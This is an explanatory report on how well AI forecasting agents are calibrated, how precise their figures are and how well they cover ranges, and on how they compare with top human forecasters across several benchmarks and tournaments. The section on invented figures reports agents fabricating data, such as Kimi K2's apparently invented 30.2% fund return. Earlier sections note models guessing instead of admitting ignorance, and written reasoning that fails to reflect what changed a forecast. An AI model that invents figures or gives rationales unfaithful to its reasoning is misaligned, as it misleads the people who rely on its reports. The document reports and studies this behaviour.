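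Some agents err towards one outcome without being too bold or too cautious in general. The models in the audit of phase 3 cancer trials were too pessimistic about whether trials would finish. On FutureSearch's 2026 benchmark, agents other than Claude Opus 5 may have the opposite bias and expect too many events to happen on time. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Claude most outperformed them, and most were questions with a deadline to which Claude had correctly given a low probability. However, events with a deadline often fail to happen, so Claude's largest wins would tend to be on such questions even if the other agents had no bias. Claude Opus 5 also made fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the other models.

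Some developers limit how extreme their bots' forecasts can be. FutureSearch keeps forecasts between 3% and 97%, and 38% of the winners in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament used something similar. A limit protects a bot from a disastrous score when it misreads a question. But with a 3% minimum, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance gets a forecast thirty times too high.

### Confidence in a fact and the probability of an event

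A deep-research agent can be very sure of its facts and still be right to give a probability near 50%. In the Nigerian strike forecast, the agent could be almost certain that the union's president had threatened a total strike and still reasonably give the strike itself a 30% probability. More research should move confidence in a factual claim towards 0% or 100%, because the answer already exists, but it may leave the probability of a future event at 60%.

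Most research on the confidence of deep-research agents concerns factual questions rather than forecasts. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied small agents that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from eight standard test sets. After ordinary training to give correct answers, an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B was right 37% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.518, mainly because its confidence was far too high.

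Xu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to move all confidences towards or away from 50%. This removed most of the overconfidence and lowered the calibration error to 0.151. But the corrected confidences carried almost no information about which answers were right. Their Brier score was 0.249, almost exactly the score for stating 50% for every answer. The chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.538, and random confidences would give 0.5.

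Training worked better. Xu and colleagues gave the agent a reward equal to its stated confidence if its answer was right, and subtracted the same amount if it was wrong. This reward is not a proper score, because an agent with a chance b of being right that states a confidence c expects to earn (2b − 1)c, so it does best by stating the highest confidence allowed whenever b is above one half. To limit this, the researchers counted confidences only between 0.1 and 0.9. The trained agent was about as accurate as before, with a calibration error of 0.178 and a Brier score of 0.220, and its correct answers had higher confidence than its incorrect ones 71% of the time.

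The team also asked its agents for their confidence after each search. The agents' confidence after the last search, before they wrote the answer, was consistently better calibrated than their confidence after writing it.

Leading commercial models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, counting only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In October 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of those questions, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

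A high guessing rate is a reason to check the facts in an agent's report, because an invented fact can distort the forecast built on it. But the rate doesn't measure whether events the agent puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Declining to answer also helps on a factual test but not in forecasting, where the person asking wants a probability even when the agent is unsure.

### Platt scaling

If an agent's errors are consistent, a formula can correct them. Platt scaling, the usual choice, works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It replaces the agent's probability p with a new probability q such that

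ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Researchers fit a and b to forecasts whose outcomes they know. If a is above 1, it pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps an underconfident agent, and if a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. b shifts all the forecasts towards yes or towards no. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at zero.

In the worked example, events that the overconfident agent forecast at 90% happened 80% of the time, and those it forecast at 10% happened 15% of the time. The best fit is a = 0.71 and b = −0.17. The log-odds of 90% are 2.197, and 0.71 × 2.197 − 0.17 = 1.39, which converts back to 80%. The same formula turns 10% into 15%, and a new forecast of 70% into 61%. For an underconfident agent with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a 70% forecast would become 78% and a 90% forecast would become 96%.

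Correcting the worked example lowers its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.1405, the lowest score a formula of this type can reach. As long as a is positive, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and the same groups, so it leaves discrimination unchanged and can remove only the miscalibration.

The best evidence that recalibration helps in live use comes from Metaculus, which applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from its tournaments in the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both small but statistically significant gains. The first-quarter tournament had 424 questions and 34 bot makers, according to Wilson and Bash, and the second-quarter tournament had 54 bot makers, according to Metaculus.

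The gain from recalibration cannot exceed the miscalibration, so the bots' average miscalibration was at least 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. All five agents in FutureSearch's table were less miscalibrated than this. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but newer agents probably have less to gain from recalibration than the early-2025 bots did.

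### When recalibration fails

Recalibrating a badly calibrated model works only if future questions resemble those used to fit the recalibration formula. If they don't, it can make the forecasts worse.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, tested several corrections on four sets of questions different from their main ones: clinical trials, golf, Kalshi markets and a general collection. Platt scaling raised the average calibration error from 17.7% to 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 14.3% to 30.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Temperature scaling lowered it to 11.8% and 9.3%, respectively.

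The accuracy figures suggest that Platt scaling went wrong by pushing every forecast from both models to the same side of 50%. After scaling, the two models had the same accuracy to two decimal places on each of the four sets, as they would if this had happened. A value of b fitted to questions where most events happen could have this effect when applied to questions where most do not. Temperature scaling has no b, so it cannot move a forecast across 50%.

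These results show the risk of careless fitting more than any flaw in Platt scaling itself. The models are old, and Liu and colleagues included the corrections as competitors to their own method. Platt scaling also made calibration worse on their main questions, though by less, which suggests the fit was poor to begin with.

An agent can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on individual topics. Suppose it gives 70% to each of 100 election events, of which 55 happen, and 70% to each of 100 economic events, of which 85 happen. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 70%. The calibration curve looks perfect and Platt scaling changes nothing, but the election forecasts are 15 points too high.

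*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in agents' confidence that they would complete a task. Averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps so far.

Developers often push the average of several forecasts away from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster knows something the others do not. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, point out that this can increase miscalibration when the forecasters share a biased starting point, as repeated runs of one model are likely to. If ten runs all give a 60% probability to an event whose real chance is 40%, a formula with a = 1.5 turns their average into 65%.

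Correction formulas also go out of date. Metaculus's 2025 analysis covered bots that were far behind its Pro forecasters, but Metaculus reported that the best bots had nearly caught up by spring 2026. A correction fitted to the older bots may not suit their successors, so each new model requires a fresh set of resolved questions.

The problem is worse for forecasts about technology. Nobody has hundreds of resolved 14-year forecasts by similar agents to correct the 7% figure for colds with. A formula fitted to questions about strikes and elections could be applied to that figure, but there is no evidence that it would make the figure more accurate.

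### Confidence inside the model

A language model's internal activity may allow a better estimate of the chance that its answer will prove right than the probability it states. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate that chance from the activations, without changing the models themselves.

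On 3,020 answers from the Eternis model, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on resolved questions and the stated probabilities were not recalibrated. Sarfati and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a separate test on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state its confidence. In that test, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

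For two general-purpose models, the probes also improved discrimination. The table gives the calibration error and the AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Error, stated | Error, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The researchers repeated the AUC comparison after excluding cases where the model had already written its answer or probability in the reasoning that the probe could read. The improvement remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash. So at least one model had information about its own reliability that its stated probability did not reflect.

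Training a probe still requires resolved questions. The team trained each GLM probe on the answers to 3,945 of them. The Eternis probe's error also rose to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed from the training questions. That was still lower than the 0.178 for the stated probabilities, but about three times the probe's error on familiar questions.

Two of the study's experiments also give reason to distrust the written rationale as a guide to confidence. In one, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt. In 460 cases the removal changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In the other, they made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the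 same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

These models received their articles in advance, but a deep-research agent uses reasoning to decide what to search for next, so its reasoning may matter more. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which users of commercial agents do not have.

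## Precision: when a figure says more than the agent knows

The precision of a forecast is how fine its figures are. For example, 7.3% is more precise than 7%, and "between 2031 and 2033" is more precise than "in the 2030s". A forecast has spurious precision if its figures are finer than the evidence or the forecaster's skill supports.

A forecast can be too precise without being overconfident. If an agent gives a 7.3% chance to each of a thousand events and 73 of them happen, it is perfectly calibrated on those events. But if it cannot tell a 6% chance from a 9% chance, the final digit carries no information about any one event, and "about 7%" would have been just as useful. A whole-number forecast can still be badly overconfident, as 99% is if only 80% of such events happen.

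When an agent forecasts a range, excessive precision and overconfidence usually go together, because giving a narrow range implies knowing a lot. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a technology will arrive between 2031 and 2033. If only half of its ranges like this contain the real date, they are both too precise and overconfident.

Researchers can look for false precision by rounding an agent's forecasts and scoring them again, by asking it the same question several times, and by counting how often its ranges contain the true value.

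### Rounding the forecasts

If the last digit of a forecast carries information, removing it should make the forecast's score worse. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015.

The researchers divided the probability scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

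| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most, but their percentage losses look large partly because their Brier scores were so low to begin with. The superforecasters' median score was 0.032, and 10% of that is only about 0.003.

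Much of the superforecasters' loss from rounding came from forecasts at the ends of the scale. The lowest of the seven bins runs from 0 to 14%, so a forecast of 1% is rounded to the midpoint, 7.1%. Rounding forecasts in this bin made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse, compared with 1% for forecasts near 50%. For the participants as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, which suggests that ordinary forecasters often gave probabilities closer to zero than their skill justified.

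Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. Other forecasters of average accuracy could use about four. These estimates are cautious because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's record.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for AI agents. A developer with resolved forecasts could run it in minutes, but the result might be inconclusive. If a perfectly calibrated agent spread its forecasts evenly between 0 and 100%, rounding them to the nearest ten points would raise its Brier score by 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, on average. On the 1,417 questions of the second Bench to the Future, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.0006, so a real loss could easily go unnoticed.

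The human results also concern short-term questions. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so the study provides no evidence that anyone can make equally fine distinctions about events in 2040.

### The difference between 7% and 8.8%

The two AI forecasts about the common cold, 7% from FutureSearch and 8.8% from Preseen, differ too little to have much effect on the score. An error of d in the forecast probability adds d² to the expected Brier score. These forecasts differ by 0.018, so even if one were exactly right, the other's expected score would be only 0.018², or about 0.0003, worse.

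Such a small error is also very hard to detect. Suppose an agent gives 7% to many events whose real chance is 8.8%. If researchers use the usual 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of finding the error, the number of resolved questions they need is about

[(1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.84 × √(0.088 × 0.912)) / 0.018]² ≈ 1,700

Distinguishing a forecast of 7% from a real chance of 8.8% would take 1,700 questions that all received 7%. The third edition of Bench to the Future has 1,907 questions in total, with forecasts at every level from very unlikely to almost certain. If the real chance were 20%, about 40 questions would do. An agent's record can therefore be enough to distinguish 7% from 20%, but hardly ever 7% from 8.8%.

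### Asking the same question again

An agent whose answer moves by several points between runs cannot justify a decimal place. The two published runs on the Nigerian strike gave 72% and 75%. In Fezzi's cancer-trial audit, a typical forecast moved by about two points between runs, and DeepSeek's sometimes jumped between 0 and 100%.

This variation makes forecasts less accurate. If an agent's runs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s, a single run's expected Brier score is s² higher than the average's. A standard deviation of two percentage points raises the expected score by 0.0004, which is more than the increase from forecasting 8.8% when the true probability is 7%.

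Some of the variation comes from the search. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) describes a test in which Google's deep-research agent was given the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. The researchers compared each pair of reports by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. The median was 0.12 for named things such as companies, products and hacking groups, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports typically shared one or two.

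Each new report also added names that the earlier ones had missed, and in most categories this had not slowed by the tenth run. The reports agreed most on countries and known hacking groups, of which there are few, and least on security products and techniques.

The study covers one agent and one question, which was not a forecasting question. Different pages may also contain the same information. Still, the study suggests that chance partly determines which sources an agent uses for a forecast. If two runs read different pages and give the same probability, the evidence may support that number, or the agent may have started with it and hardly changed it after reading the pages.

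The same agent can also reach different conclusions from identical evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined simulated data and decided whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. Three runs of a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, all agreed on only 45% of the data sets with no real pattern and 15% of those with a weak one.

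Training a model to forecast more accurately does not necessarily make its forecasts less noisy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides improvements in the Brier score into less bias, more useful information and less random noise. A model trained on the Brier score gained the most information of all the versions tested, but little of its improvement came from reduced noise.

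Asking an agent the same question several times can reveal that its forecasts are imprecise, but consistent answers can still be wrong. An agent that always starts from the same mistaken base rate may answer 7.3% every time.

### Ranges for quantities

Many forecasts estimate a quantity, and the natural answer is a range. If an agent gives a 90% range for each of many quantities, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true value. Coverage is the share of ranges that actually contain it.

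An agent can achieve high coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, so researchers also use the Winkler interval score, which penalises both width and misses. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside. Lower scores are better, so a narrow range does well on average only if it usually contains the truth. Suppose one agent gives a 90% range of 2031 to 2033 for the arrival of a technology, another gives 2029 to 2040, and the technology arrives in 2036. The first agent scores 2 + 20 × 3 = 62 and the second scores 11. If the technology had arrived in 2032, the first would have scored 2 and the second would still have scored 11.

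In *QuantSightBench*, the best test of agents' ranges, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities from the news, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The models could search a fixed archive of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. The answers came from articles from September 2025 to January 2026.

No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%, which means its ranges missed about twice as often as they should have. Grok 4 followed at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's ranges would have to be about 30% wider to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's about 90% wider.

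These figures may overstate forecasting ability, because some of the questions barely required forecasting. One sample question was how much money a year developed countries had agreed to provide for climate action in developing countries by 2035. Governments agreed on that figure, $300 billion, in November 2024. An agent that finds such an answer can safely give a very narrow range, so coverage was probably lower for quantities that were still uncertain.

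The models adjusted their ranges to the difficulty of the question, but not enough. Most had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was above 100,000. In a separate test without search, more reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Qin and Andriushchenko did not specify a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who asks only for "a range" on questions like these can expect it to miss about a third of the time. Asking for a 90% range helps, but the range will still be right less than 90% of the time.

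Newer models still have this problem. *CausalDS* (2026) tested agents on data analysis, including estimates of how much one thing affects another. Ranges were the weakest area for every model. GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value only 46% of the time. The exams included few questions of this kind, but the shortfall is too large for chance to explain. Estimating an effect from data does, however, differ from forecasting.

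Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same overconfidence in rough numerical estimates, where the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time on average. They suggest that a model behaves as if it had considered only the middle of the distribution of possible answers. If so, a model's central estimate may be reasonable even when its range is much too narrow.

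The same team corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on past questions to calculate how much to widen new ranges. Coverage rose to 99%, and the interval score improved by 54%. Like Platt scaling, the method needs resolved questions similar to the new ones, which long-range technology forecasts lack.

### Dates

There is much less evidence on dates than on quantities. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,256 Metaculus questions, some of which ask for a date or a quantity. But it covers only small, old models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, tested on at most 26 questions about dates. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible error, the GPT-2, Pythia, BLOOM and LLaMA models all scored between 0.97 and 1.

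The results for quantities are hard to interpret because GPT-2 XL's apparent skill depends on the measure used. It had an almost perfect 0.03 on a scaled measure of percentage error but 0.75 on a scaled measure of absolute error.

The benchmark does not measure coverage either, because each model gave a single date and a level of confidence, with no range. The researchers converted the confidence into the width of a bell curve around the date, then compared that curve with one based on the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. In the paper's example of the format, the question is when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, and the answer is 1 August 2024 with a confidence of 0.85. It is unclear what 85% confidence in a single day would mean, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

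A study of more recent models, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), found that all of them were overconfident about dates. Many models' predictions also clustered around particular dates, such as mid-2025 for LLaMA 3.3. This clustering can look like skill if the events in the test happen to fall near those dates. It also means that an exact date in a report may come from the model's tendency to predict certain dates and not from the evidence it found.

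Another weakness of date-forecast tests is that they can include only events that have already happened. If researchers collect these events in 2026, they leave out everything that is taking longer than expected, so an agent that habitually predicts dates that are too early will look better than it is. No coverage figure from current agents exists for a range such as 2031 to 2033.

### Invented figures

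Sometimes a precise figure in a report has no evidence to support it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO studied about 1,000 reports by deep-research agents in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). They wrote 100 research tasks, called FINDER, with 419 checklist items for marking the reports, and sorted the agents' failures into 14 types, a scheme they call DEFT. The most common type, at 18.95% of all failures, was invented content that looked professional, such as made-up data, methods or case studies.

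Kimi K2 was asked to compare the investment philosophies of Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. It wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023. Duan invests privately and does not generally publish such results, so the researchers concluded that the figure was probably invented. In the same report, Kimi K2 wrote that he had built a $60 million position in Apple within six weeks.

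The task asked for "authoritative empirical data support", which may have encouraged the model to supply figures it did not have. The decimal makes the claim more believable, because readers assume that someone who writes 30.2% has looked it up. Invented inputs can also distort a forecast. Money growing at 30.2% a year reaches about 40 times its original amount in 14 years, compared with about 23 times at 25%.

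The 18.95% is a share of the failures, not of the reports or their claims. It may be too high, because the researchers used language models to help identify failures, and these models could mistake recent facts for inventions. In a sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked "Obsidian Bases" as fictional software, although the note-taking program Obsidian added a feature by that name in 2025. Most of the agents in the study are now more than a year old.

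### The case for fine-grained numbers

Vague language can be worse than an overly precise figure, so agents need not limit themselves to round numbers or words. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

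Small distinctions can also be informative when a forecaster is unsure of them. Someone who cannot decide between 10% and 15% may reasonably say 12%, and rounding that to 10% loses part of the judgment. Rounding made the superforecasters' forecasts less accurate, which shows that some people's finer distinctions contain information. An agent with similar skill might make equally useful distinctions, but that would need to be tested separately.

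Small differences between probabilities matter most near 0% and 100%. If a disaster has a real chance of 0.1%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. But someone who uses that forecast to buy insurance will overestimate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

An odd decimal may also legitimately come from combining several runs. If eight runs give 7, 9, 8, 10, 7, 9, 11 and 9%, their average is 8.75%, even though each run gave only a whole percentage. Rounding each run to the nearest ten before averaging would have lost information, because all eight would have become 10%.

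The spread of the runs shows how many digits of the average are worth reporting. In this example the standard error is about half a percentage point, so "about 9%" is a fair summary of the agent's typical forecast. The full set of answers, which run from 7% to 11%, is more informative.

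## How the agents compare with the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, though people still dispute how close the two are. The evidence comes from three live contests. Metaculus runs two of them, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench.

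### Ten Pros against ten bots

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for bots, most of which are forecasting scaffolds. The main tournament repeats every four months with $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

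Ten Pro forecasters answered a random third of these questions, 99 in all. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. Metaculus hid these from the bots, so the bots could not copy them. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days, so they may have had slightly fresher news.

Metaculus compares the Pros with a team of ten bots, which it chooses by ranking all 173 bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer. With that many bots, some will do well on any set of questions through luck, so if Metaculus chose the ten best on the Pros' own questions, it would count their luck as skill. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

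The head-to-head score for one question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where each probability is the one the team gave to the outcome that happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros say 70% and the bots say 60%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70) = −15.42. If it does not, the Pros gave 30% to what happened and the bots gave 40%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = +28.77. If the Pros are right that the chance is 70%, the bots can expect 0.7 × (−15.42) + 0.3 × 28.77 = −2.16, a loss of about two points per question.

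The table gives the average score for each season in which Pros took part, up to the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the typical ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. For example, e^(−0.2003) is about 0.82, so in the second quarter of 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

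| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 100% |

The improvement from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026 is too large to be luck. The two intervals are far apart, even though the seasons had only 93 and 99 questions, respectively. The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

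### A gap too small to detect

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The summer interval in the table is calculated from this p-value, and it includes the possibility that the bots are more than six points behind or six points ahead. The spring result is more informative because its interval is narrower, even though its gap was larger.

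A test of this size can miss differences that matter. Given the variation seen in spring, a test with 99 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In the earlier example, the bots forecast ten percentage points too low and lost about two points per question. Even if they had made that mistake on every question all season, the test would probably have missed it. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years of tournaments at the current rate.

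In spring, the Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if both sides had an equal chance of winning each question. This figure seems to favour the Pros more strongly, but a forecaster can win most questions just by being bolder. For example, if events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 70% on the 70% of occasions when the event happens, but loses by more on the rest. The bots won by larger margins on many of the questions they won, which is why the average was close to zero.

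Results by type of question are even less certain. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 27 questions about quantities. A year earlier they had lost on all three, with scores of −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2. The way Metaculus combines forecasts may help explain the good result on quantities. Single models tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but Metaculus mixes the distributions of a team's members, and the mixture is wider than a typical member's own forecast.

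A single agent will probably do worse than the team results suggest. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. These rankings are noisy, and they are slightly unfair to the bots because each Pro could learn from the other nine.

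### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete directly on about fifty questions. The autumn 2026 edition has a $5,000 prize pool, according to Metaculus. Bots have climbed the rankings quickly. In 2025 a bot that Metaculus built on OpenAI's o1 came 25th, and later that year Mantic's system became the first bot in the top ten, placing eighth out of 549, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

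An AI then won a seasonal Cup for the first time, according to a September 2026 Economist article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

Those standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and attributes this to the amount of research they can do. He writes that an agent can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. De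 Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict contests.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. It has fewer questions and many more entrants, so luck strongly influences who comes first. Most entrants are amateurs, and most answer only some of the questions. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and that the bot was 33rd among them too. A bot can therefore beat most of the field largely by answering every question. An AI win still means that the AI outscored the strongest regular participants, which no bot had done before.

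### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Metaculus's Pros are a different group from the superforecasters of Tetlock's research. Only ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and it does so indirectly. Its overall score gives equal weight to two kinds of question, dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. An example would be whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today. The market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

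The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. Comparing raw Brier scores would favor whoever had the easier questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. In simplified form, it compares each forecaster with a common reference. For example, the superforecasters might score 0.10 on questions where the reference scores 0.16, and an AI system might later score 0.09 on questions where the reference scores 0.13. The AI system has the better Brier score, but the superforecasters are ahead after adjustment because they beat the reference by 0.06 and the AI system beat it by only 0.04.

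The result depends on how well the reference measures difficulty. If a fair reference score for the later questions were 0.15 instead of 0.13, the AI system would also be 0.06 ahead of the reference, and the comparison would be a tie. Such errors become more likely as time passes since the 2024 questions and the models, the news and the mix of questions change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was Cassi's, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that it was as accurate as they were, followed by two xAI entries (0.15 and 0.16) and one from Google DeepMind (0.14). The superforecasters' median forecast was still at the top of the table that accompanied the announcement. On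 market questions, however, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry became the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters.

As in FutureEval, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality, and a noisier benchmark would make any difference harder to detect. A p-value of 0.14 is mild evidence that DeepMind's entry was worse. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that many intervals overlap, that more resolved questions could change the ranking, and that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

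The result came earlier than most forecasts suggested. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These predictions could still be about right, because they were about beating the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* when he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans.

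### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism of the parity claim has come from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells superforecasters' predictions. It objects mainly to the human baseline. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says an average of about eight people answered each question, under time pressure. The company's client projects ordinarily involve at least 16 people, who challenge each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

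This is a good reason to think that ForecastBench underestimates what superforecasters can do. FutureEval avoids most of the problem, because ten Pros answer the same questions as the bots at almost the same time and can discuss them. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's results as support, since the Pros had led every comparison by a large margin. That description fits the seasons up to mid-2025, but not the two seasons of 2026.

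Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, replies that Pros are not superforecasters. He writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the company considers only people who have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, and that its method depends on bringing together a diverse, trained group. Hatch gives no figures to show that such a group is more accurate than Metaculus's Pros. He has invited the leading AI companies to a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring for both sides, and says none has accepted.

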